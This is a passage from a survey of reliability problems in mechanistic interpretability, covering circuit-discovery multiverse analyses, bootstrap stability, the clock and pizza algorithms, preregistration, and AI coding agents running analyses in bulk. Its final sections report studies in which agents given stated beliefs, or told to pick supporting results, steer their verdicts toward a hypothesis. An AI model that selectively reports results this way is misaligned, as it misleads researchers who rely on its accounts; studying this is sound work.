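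Analysts also have to decide how to test a finished circuit. They can remove whole components or single edges, and they can replace an activation with zero, an average or a value from another prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven published studies and found that no two made the same set of choices. It also found that small differences in these choices can greatly change how well a circuit appears to reproduce the model's behaviour.

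### A multiverse of 15,840 analyses

In August 2026, Ajay Mahale published *Explanation Multiplicity*, a multiverse analysis of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of choices and reports the whole spread of results. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and registered the plan before the main run.

| Choice | Options |
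|---|---|
| Method for scoring edges | 7 |
| What replaces a removed activation | 7 |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 |
| Metric for evaluating circuits | 4 |
| Threshold | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 |

Two of the seven replacements don't use corrupted prompts, so the plan had 18,480 combinations. One scoring method crashed every time because of a bug in the software library, which Mahale deliberately left unfixed. That left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, so 7,561 produced a result.

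Mahale did this work because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. If circuits are to serve as evidence, two competent analysts should reach compatible conclusions about the same model. A fixed program therefore converted each circuit into a short statement of where most of it lay (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed).

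Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of the combinations, was that the behaviour was in the early layers and the circuit was distributed. The second most common, produced by 28.5%, was that the behaviour was in the late layers and the circuit was sparse. With nine different statements in total, the disagreement rate could not have exceeded about 89%.

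Agreeing on any one choice would not solve the problem. If all analysts used the same metric, the disagreement rate would fall to 59.4%, but fixing any other choice would leave it above 70%. Changing the random sample of prompts made almost no difference. Moving the boundaries between the size categories changed the rate only slightly, to between 70% and 77%.

The circuits also shared few edges. Mahale measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 4%.

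That figure exaggerates the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit overlaps with it by only 0.1%. Based on the published counts of circuits at each size, 47% of the pairs differ too much in size to overlap by more than 4%. Almost all the other pairs overlap by more than that. The median therefore mainly reflects how much circuit size varies with the settings, and it is poor evidence that circuits of similar size share almost no edges.

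### Circuit size and random circuits

Circuit size also affects the statements. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges, nearly a third of the model's edges, led to the same statement. It must be the one about early layers, because no other statement about large circuits is common enough to cover them all. These circuits therefore account for two thirds of that statement's total, and "early" and "late" conflict partly because one comes largely from very large circuits and the other from very small ones.

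To remove this effect, Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped the size category from the statement. The disagreement rate fell to 27.1%, still above the 20% limit set in advance. That rate includes circuits of 5,000 and 10,000 edges, which never disagreed with others of their own size. About 45% of equal-sized pairs disagreed among circuits of up to 2,000 edges when the size category was restored.

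To estimate how often circuits would disagree if they contained no information about the task, Mahale also drew a random circuit with the same number of edges as each discovered one, converted it into a statement in the same way, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. Across all sizes, the random circuits disagreed 67.7% of the time, which made the discovered circuits look less stable than random ones. But when the circuits being compared were the same size, discovered circuits disagreed 27% of the time and random ones 42%.

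| Edges | Discovered circuits | Disagreement between discovered circuits | Disagreement between random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The reversal happened because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP in the model, and all such circuits yield the same statement. Nearly half of the random circuits were this large, and their automatic agreement lowered the overall rate. A null model has to match the real results in size and be able to produce different answers. The random circuits meet both conditions up to about 200 edges, where the discovered circuits are consistently more stable. From 500 to 2,000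 edges, the random circuits agree more, but only because they cover everything.

The comparison at equal size also depends heavily on the smallest circuits, because it weights each size by its number of pairs and more than half of the pairs come from 10-edge circuits.

Mahale's result covers only one model and one task. As of August 2026, Mahale had registered a smaller repeat on Pythia-160M but had not run it. Discarding the combinations that failed also skewed the results. Almost no combinations failed when the metric was comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit, but 78% failed when it was sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the remaining combinations instead of the planned 25%.

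Mahale calls the measured disagreement rate a lower bound because the software library doesn't include every defensible method. But adding the missing methods could lower the rate if they agreed with the most common statement. The rate also weights every combination equally, although researchers use some far more often than others.

### Noise in the scores

The random sample of prompts mattered little in Mahale's multiverse, but it mattered more in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026). They treat a circuit as an estimate from a limited sample and ask how much it would change with another sample. In GPT-2 small, they patched every edge exactly and recorded its score on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, which approximates these scores, it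 often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over prompts reduces the effect of variation between them, so this variation doesn't by itself make a circuit unreliable. If an edge's standard deviation equals its mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 10% of the mean. An edge that scores far above the threshold will stay in the circuit, but one near the threshold may drop out when the prompts change. When many edges lie near the threshold, small differences in scores therefore have a large effect on the circuit.

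To measure the effect, Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped the original dataset, drawing prompts from it at random with replacement to make 100 new datasets, and repeated the whole search on each. Circuits from two of these datasets overlapped by 56%, averaged over three tasks and three models. The overlap was 79% with new prompts from the same source and 80% with paraphrased prompts. This order is surprising because a new sample should change the average scores about as much as a resample of the same size. The bootstrap may therefore overstate how much a circuit would change if another researcher collected new prompts.

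The choice of settings had larger effects in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. On indirect object identification, two ways of estimating the scores gave circuits of 6 and 9 edges with one edge in common. But neither circuit explains the behaviour, since each disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of the prompts. The task about later years gives better evidence, because its two circuits each disagreed with the model on only a fifth of the prompts. Those circuits had 28 and 10 edges, with three in common.

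Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its bootstrap versions overlap by more than 80% on average. But high overlap can also be an artifact of the method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models. Two scoring methods gave circuits for the same task that overlapped by 23%, while one of those methods gave circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 56%.

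The circuits from that method contained mostly the same MLPs whatever the task. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Such circuits could pass a stability test without revealing anything specific about the task. The circuits Li and Subramani built from individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one prompt to the next.

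Another response is to keep only the edges that survive under many settings. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) did this for circuits built from learned features, varying two pruning thresholds. If the settings had simply run from loose to strict, the edges that survived all of them would have been those that survived the strictest, so Parekh paired strict values of one threshold with loose values of the other. Patching the surviving components moved the model's answer much further than patching the same number of components with similar estimated influence. This is good evidence that the surviving components matter, but the method varies only the thresholds, so an artifact common to all the settings would also survive.

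### Many circuits, one mechanism

Different circuits can give the same explanation. If edges A and B carry the same information, a circuit with A and a circuit with B describe the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) that much of the variation between circuits is of this kind.

They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to predict D. There were five conditions: four in which all the words in a prompt came from one frequency band, and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Each circuit did better than 100 random circuits with the same number of edges.

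Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped 1 to 3 percentage points more than circuits from different bands, which could suggest that the models process rare and common words differently. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. The gain on the other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band, so these edges help with copying in general and are not specialised for words of a certain frequency.

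In the four larger models, the edges common to all five conditions lost some accuracy, and the edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of that loss. Repeated runs gave similar results. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band, yet each circuit worked about as well on the prompts from another run as on its own prompts.

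Tests like these might miss a real difference, so the researchers also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and answer from memory when given another. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that the two behaviors used different components, and the same tests detected the difference. This control makes the negative result for word frequency much more convincing.

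The way researchers test a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component if any one of its edges is in the circuit, which can make an incomplete circuit look complete. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all conditions scored 85 percentage points higher in accuracy when tested this way than when only those edges were kept.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

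To test whether different circuits might do the same thing, Mahale checked whether they got the same prompts right. The circuits agreed on 60% of prompts. But two circuits that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of prompts by chance if their errors are unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for such agreement, was 0.015, barely above the 0 expected by chance. Mahale takes this as proof that the circuits are not interchangeable.

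The number supports the argument less than it appears to. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on the circuits' size. If a circuit counts as right when it prefers the correct name to the other one, 51% is about what guessing would give. Circuits that can't do the task will make unrelated errors, but they aren't rival explanations of how the model does it. They may have been kept because comprehensiveness is higher for edges whose removal does damage, even if those edges can't do the task alone. The near-zero kappa of the accurate circuits is more relevant, but Mahale doesn't state whether all circuits were tested on the same prompts. If they weren't, kappa would be near zero whatever the circuits did.

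A similar correction weakens one argument for a single mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits from the four larger models agreed on 78–93% of prompts. But those circuits had average accuracies of 88–96%, so they would agree on about 79–92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. Their case for a single mechanism therefore depends on the transfer between bands and on experiments that swapped internal activations between conditions.

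The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but not the method, and their circuits were accurate and similar in size. Mahale changed the method and included circuits that differed in size by a factor of 1,000. Both studies could be right if one method finds interchangeable versions of a mechanism and other methods find something else.

A tiny circuit for indirect object identification shows how this might happen. Chen and colleagues found that the model chose the right name 86.7% of the time with all but three edges set to zero. Those edges run from the input through the first MLP and head 7 of layer 10 to the output. Wang and colleagues had identified that head as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of names. With nothing to guide its attention, the head attends equally to every word, so it probably lowers the score of "John" twice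 and that of "Mary" once. This gives the right answer by counting names, without the steps that Wang and colleagues described. A circuit can therefore reproduce a behaviour through a different mechanism from the one the intact model mainly uses.

A fair comparison would use circuits of similar size that all do the task well, tested on the same new prompts. Logit differences would be more informative than accuracy, because accurate circuits make few errors. If the circuits share a mechanism, their logit differences should rise and fall together across prompts, and activations from one should still work when patched into another. The most useful prompts would be those on which the proposed mechanisms would give different answers. Finally, running the tests on a network with two known mechanisms would show whether they can distinguish the two.

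Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested circuits across versions of a task, such as active and passive sentences. For indirect object identification, they made 21 comparisons in three models. Each circuit worked on the other's version in 3 comparisons, only one did in 14, and neither did in 4. The 4 comparisons where neither worked are the best evidence that a single task can involve more than one mechanism, because when only one circuit works on the other's version, it may just be larger or more general.

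Rai and colleagues also found that good performance doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. When they ran circuit discovery on a mixture of arithmetic problems and questions about which object is in which box, they got one circuit that did well on both. The circuit they had found for each task alone did poorly on the other task. A researcher who assumed the mixture was one task could not have discovered the mistake from the circuit's score.

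### Proposals for auditing

Disputes of this kind can last for years. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five or six objects. They concluded that the networks used a different algorithm from the one Chughtai and colleagues had reported for the same problem. A third group later found that both accounts were partly correct but could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

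*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, June 2026) uses this case to argue for common auditing standards. It proposes a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of published work, and revise them at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as running a method on random models or trying several kinds of corrupted prompt. Auditors would also trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on.

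Lan and colleagues propose such a system but don't test whether it would catch errors. In their example, a new analysis resolved the conflict, and a checklist might not have. But a record of how each group had tested its algorithm could have shown sooner that the results were not comparable. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and want guidelines to set only minimum requirements.

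Mahale answers their call with a numerical rule. Anyone filing a statement based on a circuit would list all the defensible combinations of choices, run them, and report the share that gives the most common statement. A regulator would accept the evidence only if this share reached a set level, such as 80%, and wouldn't have to decide which method is correct. In Mahale's own multiverse the share was 41.1%, so the evidence would fail. Even the simplest statement Mahale tried, with only two possible versions, reached 73%.

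A company could raise its share by listing fewer choices or making the statement vaguer, so someone else would have to check both the list and the statement. Agreement alone is also not enough, because random circuits with 1,000 or more edges all lead to the same statement and would pass Mahale's rule with a share of 100%.

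## Predictions registered in advance and tested on new networks

Mahale's rule relies on many analyses of the same model, whereas preregistration commits the researcher to one analysis in advance. The researcher writes down the hypothesis, the method and the result that would count as success, then files this plan with a public registry, which records the filing date.

### What a preregistration contains

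*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for experiments that use language models in place of human subjects. Most of it would also suit work on a model's internals. The researcher specifies the exact model version, gives every prompt in full, and states the main outcome, the statistical test, the threshold and the rules for discarding data. An interpretability plan would also need to specify the layer, the token position and the null model.

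The template includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried before registering the prediction. Testing fifteen prompts and registering one is not necessarily wrong, but the researcher may have kept that prompt because it gave the expected answer.

*False-Positive Psychology* showed how much the freedom to switch outcomes or drop conditions can increase the rate of false positives. A registered plan removes that freedom, or at least makes any departure visible. It also stops researchers from presenting a hypothesis as a prediction when they formed it after seeing the results.

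*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that numerical pass marks make failures "sharp instead of negotiable", because a researcher who misses the mark can't quietly switch to a weaker claim. One failure in that project led to the discovery that, late in training, attribution patching scores ran opposite to the measured effects of patching.

The evidence that registration helps comes mostly from psychology. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had significant results but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This is consistent with registration removing false positives, although researchers who register may also choose different questions.

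### Models that anyone can already examine

In a clinical trial, researchers register their plan before the data exist. But anyone can query a released language model in seconds, so a researcher could study one for months before registering the most striking pattern as a prediction. Rerunning the same prompts would then give the same numbers, and the registration date would not show that the prediction came before the result.

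Because queries are cheap, researchers can also easily search through many versions of an experiment. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect.

Some researchers disclose what they already know when they register a prediction. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) registered its hypotheses after data collection had begun, and disclosed in the registration that one model's accuracy on two benchmarks was already known. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) fixed its decision rule before anyone inspected the measurements of Gemma's features, and kept a public record of every change. The result was the opposite of the prediction, so the researcher probably didn't steer the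 analysis towards the expected answer. In both cases, readers still have to trust the researcher's account of what was seen and when.

Testing a prediction on something new requires less trust from readers. New prompts are the easiest option, and they can show that a pattern isn't peculiar to the sentences that suggested it. But the pattern could still be peculiar to one network, so newly trained networks are a harder test. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) set aside three random seeds, trained networks with them, and left those networks unexamined for a later round of registered predictions.

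Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, tested whether learning can continue while the training loss hardly changes. They chose a window from update 4,500 to update 12,000 before training 20 new networks on modular addition. In all 20, the loss varied by less than 8% within the window while accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90%. For deeper networks, they also reported windows chosen after the runs. Those results are weaker evidence because a search through a long run is likely to find a flat stretch somewhere.

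### Three hundred new recurrent networks

Bugaud (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, builds a whole procedure around new networks, with three stages called predict, intervene and validate. The test case was the Elman network, a small recurrent network whose memory is a list of numbers called its state. Each symbol it reads updates the state:

new state = tanh(W × old state + u)

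Here W is a matrix of learned weights, u is a vector that depends on the symbol, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1.

The proposed mechanism was "input-invariant dimensions" of the state. A state with a single number shows how something like this could serve as memory. Suppose W is 2 and u always lies between −0.3 and 0.3. If the state is at least 0.8, the next state is at least tanh(2 × 0.8 − 0.3), or 0.86, so it stays above 0.8 however long the sequence is. If some symbol had a u of −1, two of them in a row would take the state from 0.8 to 0.07 and erase the memory. An analyst can check this from the weights alone, and so predict how a network will handle long sequences before running it on them.

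In the first stage, the researcher turns the mechanism into a rule for classifying networks and registers the rule before generating the test data. Bugaud's rule had an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new networks, which means that a random network with the predicted property had a 97% chance of scoring higher than a random one without it. Guessing would give 50%. At the registered cutoff, 97.8% of the networks the rule selected had the property, and it selected 92.0% of all the networks with the property.

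The 97.8% is hard to judge without knowing how common the property was. If both percentages describe all 300 networks, they correspond to whole numbers of networks only if at least 237 had the property. Predicting the property for every network would then have been right at least 79% of the time. The AUROC, by contrast, does not depend on how common the property is.

Bugaud tested 15 candidate hypotheses against registered thresholds, and 13 failed. Without registration, a paper could have left those 13 out. Picking the best of 15 hypotheses can't explain the AUROC, because the best of 15 rules that predict no better than chance would typically score below 0.7 on 300 networks.

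In the second stage, researchers change the weights or hold part of the state fixed, then check whether the network's behaviour breaks as predicted. All 393 of Bugaud's changes to the proposed mechanism broke the behaviour as predicted, in a design that controlled for other explanations. If the trials were independent, the true rate of failed predictions is below about 0.8% with 95% confidence. In the third stage, researchers freeze every setting and test whether the claim holds under new conditions. It held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale.

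This test is much stronger than those applied to most interpretability claims, and small networks make it possible. Training 300 of them takes little compute, and the task can generate unlimited sequences with known right answers. The mechanism also has a mathematical definition, so the same rule applies to every network. A claim that a certain attention head in GPT-2 copies names can't be tested this way, because a retrained GPT-2 may not have such a head in the same place.

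Related work shows how narrow the claim is. Bugaud's *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?* proves that a similar guarantee is possible only for tasks in which the answer can become permanently "yes", such as detecting whether a pattern has occurred. This excludes counting symbols modulo some number. *Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation* used the theory to design a training method and made a blind prediction for a new problem size. The method worked in 20 of 20 networks, against 0 of 20 with the baseline. But the guarantee held for only 1 of 20 GRUs, a more complex recurrent design, and for none of 20 LSTMs. Testing more Elman networks therefore supports a claim only about Elman networks.

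### The clock and the pizza

Researchers can also train hundreds of networks on modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to compute the remainder of a + b after division by 59 and concluded that the transformers used two different algorithms.

Both algorithms start by placing the numbers around a circle. The number a goes to the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a whole-number multiple of 2π/59. The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points in a way that adds their angles, like moving an hour hand forward. It then gives each possible answer c the score

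cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the right answer.

The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 4, 2 + 3 and 11 + 6 all give 5, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only needs to work out which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint. The score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

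The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It's zero for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, so the network can't determine which line the midpoint is on. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of w.

Attention can multiply two inputs, whereas the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared a transformer with normal attention to one with constant attention, using two measures. Gradient symmetricity is high if the output responds in the same way to small changes in either input, and distance irrelevance is high if the score of the right answer doesn't depend on a − b.

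| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention ("pizza") | 99% | 0.17 |
| Normal attention ("clock") | 33% | 0.85 |

With one circle kept at a time in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs and the clock formula about 75%. The clock formula explains 81% of the variance even for a perfect pizza network, so 75% could look like a good fit without the comparison. The 81% follows from the factor |cos|, which is the only difference between the two formulas. Its average is 2/π, and the square of that average divided by the average of cos², which is 1/2, is 8/π², or 0.81. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same figure with synthetic outputs, and found that the pizza formula likewise explains 81% of the variance for a perfect clock.

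Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the two kinds of network use equivalent representations. They grouped the neurons that share a frequency f and studied the input each neuron receives before its nonlinearity. Earlier work had found that this input is approximately

cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + φ′), with θa = 2πfa/59 and θb = 2πfb/59

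where φ and φ′ are constants that each neuron learns. If φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, the whole group depends on just two numbers, cos θa + cos θb and sin θa + sin θb. Apart from a factor of 2, these are the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, and they fill a disc. If φ and φ′ are unrelated, the group needs four numbers and forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither case gives the clock's point, which requires a product of something that depends on a and something that depends on b.

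They downloaded the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and plotted one frequency group from each. Both plots showed the disc, and in each group two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance. The method doesn't produce discs automatically. When they applied it to a network that receives its two inputs side by side instead of added together, it gave four components that each explained about 25% of the variance.

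They also trained many new networks of four designs (703 of each according to the appendix, though the main text can be read as 703 in all). For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. This pair lies on the line a = b if φ and φ′ are equal. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the pairs from networks with constant and normal attention were 0.03 apart, while each was 0.17 to 0.20 from those of the side-by-side design.

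Zhong and colleagues had also trained many networks, but they sorted them with measures based on two networks that differed sharply. In the larger new sample, networks with normal attention and those with constant attention overlap, and neither measure always separates them.

It's less clear that the algorithms are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write that the two designs are very close under all metrics, but in their table they label the difference in gradient symmetricity "very strong", at 0.78. They also report that a few neurons in the normal-attention networks contain a term in a + b, as the clock's multiplication would produce. When Zhong and colleagues reduced each example network to a single circle, the pizza network failed at particular values of a − b, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. If both networks relied only on the disc, both should fail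 at those values. There is good evidence that the first layer usually contains a disc in both designs, but the networks may use it differently.

Later papers have not settled on one description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, described clock and pizza networks as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites that work but presents the clock and the pizza as two solutions. A registered test could help if the two sides first agreed on what "the same algorithm" predicts. They could, for example, state how accuracy should vary with a − b when only one circle remains, set a pass mark, and train a hundred new networks of each design.

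### Waiting for the next language model

Few researchers can train a hundred large language models, but companies often release new ones. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes using the next release as the test. The researcher develops the analysis on current models, registers it along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs it on the first eligible model released. The proposal concerns models that researchers use to label data, but the logic also applies to studies of a model's internals.

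Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the truth. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the right answer was always no. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful "hack" if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to pick the second day at least 53% of the time.

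| Task | Hacks | Failed on the next model | Results over the mark, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) | 12% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) | 24% |

The last column, calculated from the published results, gives the share of all valid combinations that crossed the mark. In the diary task, hacks carried over to the next model 27% of the time, only slightly more often than combinations overall crossed the mark, so most of these hacks were probably noise, which a fresh test removes. In the review task, hacks carried over 26% of the time, about twice the overall rate, so some of those prompts seem to bias more than one model.

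Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model, GPT 5.4, failed on Grok. Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate. The registration also had not listed GPT 5.4 among the earlier models, but this doesn't affect the conclusion, because with GPT 5.3, the latest model it did list, the count would have been five failures out of five.

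Using a newer model would not have been enough on its own. Grok 4.20 and three of the five eligible models after it had hackable combinations, so a researcher free to search would have found one. The protocol also didn't hide real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, a test on the next model detected the difference about as often as a repeat test on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

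### Objections to registering

Researchers found many of the patterns in earlier sections by exploring without a hypothesis, so they could not have registered them in advance. Engels and colleagues, for example, found the calendar circles by inspecting hundreds of plots. A researcher can still explore one set of networks or prompts, register the patterns found there, and test them on another set. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) shows how to report a mix of exploratory and registered work. It labels every analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or an unplanned analysis for which the researchers wrote down beforehand how they would interpret the result. In one registered test, the gain was 6.4 points, below the pass mark of 8.25, and the paper lists the result as unclear.

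A registered plan can also be too vague or too easy. Almost any result could satisfy a prediction of "circular structure in the middle layers." Thomas and colleagues suggest that an outsider reading the plan should be able to tell whether a newly released model qualifies for the test. The same standard could apply to whether a result confirms the prediction. A plan can set explicit criteria and still be less demanding than it appears. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) registered four hypotheses about small language models, each with its own criterion, but the fourth largely restates the first, so they amount to fewer than four separate tests. A dishonest researcher could also register many plans and report only the one that worked. Registries try to prevent this by blocking near-duplicates or making every plan public after a delay.

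A bad null model is a more serious problem, because registration can make an artifact look well tested. If Park and colleagues had registered their prediction of right angles between WordNet categories, it would have passed in Gemma, LLaMA and probably the next model, since shuffled vectors pass too. The registered study of GPT-2 circuits likewise needed random circuits of matching size before its disagreement rates meant much. The best safeguard is to register the null models as well. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* registered null models for an overlap between activation patterns produced by changing a digit. Swapping a word gave 0.89 times as much overlap and adding random noise gave 1.07 times as much, so the overlap had little to do with digits.

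Almost nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model to check a claim about its internals. Testing the claim on the next release is a partial substitute, but only if researchers can access that model's activations, which usually requires public weights. Because the new model may have a different number of layers, they have to register a rule for finding the layer, such as choosing the one where a probe does best on a separate set of prompts, rather than a fixed number like "layer 18". Even if the prediction holds, it might only be because both models learned the pattern from similar training text.

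## Analyses run in bulk by AI agents

Preregistration protects a result by limiting how many analyses a researcher can choose from, but AI coding agents make extra analyses almost free. These agents are language models that write and run programs, then use the output to select the next step. An agent can fit a hundred versions of a statistical model in about 15 minutes for less than two dollars, so one researcher can run thousands of analyses and look only at the best. Agents can also help with this problem by saving every attempt, which human analysts seldom do. A researcher can also restart an agent with no memory of its earlier result, which is impossible with a person.

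The most careful measurements of these effects concern analyses of ordinary datasets in economics, political science and health research. Interpretability has only a few related studies so far.

### Agents with opposed beliefs

Miao and colleagues gave agents with opposed beliefs four questions, including whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Twenty agents worked on each side of each question. Each agent received a short statement of belief and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. It fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, with access to all its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 as its finding. The agents mostly passed methodological review.

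On immigration, the two sides' average findings differed by 0.020, meaning that they disagreed by 2 percentage points about how much welfare support changes when the immigrant share rises by one point. Human teams with opposed views had differed by 0.028 on the same data. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship, the two sides still differed by 0.008. The choice of analysis can therefore produce a gap by itself, although the gap was larger with the real data.

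The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap grew as the agents reacted to what they found, and again when they picked their final models. In one case, two agents got almost the same small negative estimate from a simple model. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated it as evidence, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. Both responses are defensible, so a reviewer who sees only the final model has little to object to. Review was also a loose standard, since the human experts who checked a sample of the analyses often disagreed with one another.

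### Turning the variation into a measure

Miao and colleagues propose an Agentic Bootstrap, which keeps the data fixed and resamples the analysis, whereas an ordinary bootstrap resamples the data and repeats one analysis. For the immigration question, they pooled the work of 60 agents, a third of them with no stated belief. The agents produced about 6,000 models for about $100, and 4,392 of them passed review.

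The middle 95% of these models had z-scores from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. In effect size, this range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. A confidence interval therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty on this question.

The method scores a reported result t with an "m-value":

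m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below t) and (share at or above t)

A result in the middle of the collection has an m-value near 1, and a result has an m-value of 0.03 if only 1.5% of the analyses are more extreme in the same direction. If the human teams had reported random draws from the collection, 5% of their results would have had m-values below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%. Among the teams' statistically significant results it was 40%, compared with 16.7% among the agents' significant results.

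Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting, but it is not proof. Some of the human results may be extreme because about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried. The m-value also depends on which agents, beliefs and prompts produced the collection, although the human results ranked in much the same order against a collection built with another company's agent.

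The method could extend Mahale's multiverse analysis of GPT-2 circuits, which gave every combination of settings equal weight. Agents would instead weight each option by how often they chose it, and they could try options not listed in any software library. But researchers can't detect a method artifact from an m-value. For example, nearly every version of the first right-angle test on word categories would have found right angles, so that result would have had an unremarkable m-value.

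### Estimates and verdicts

A stated belief had much less effect in another study of the same immigration question. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each under three prompts. One was neutral, another told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, and the third told it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted that hypothesis.

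| Prompt | Claude Code runs supporting the hypothesis (of 20) | Codex runs supporting it (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| Stated belief | 5 | 4 |
| Instruction to select supporting results | 18 | 5 |

The stated belief changed both agents' choices of method but barely changed their average estimate, which went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both. Their verdicts changed no more than chance would explain. The instruction to select supporting results also hardly changed the estimates, but it did change Claude Code's verdicts, so a reader who checked only the estimates would have missed its effect. In Claude Code's runs, the share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals, while the share of supporting verdicts rose from 10% to 90%.

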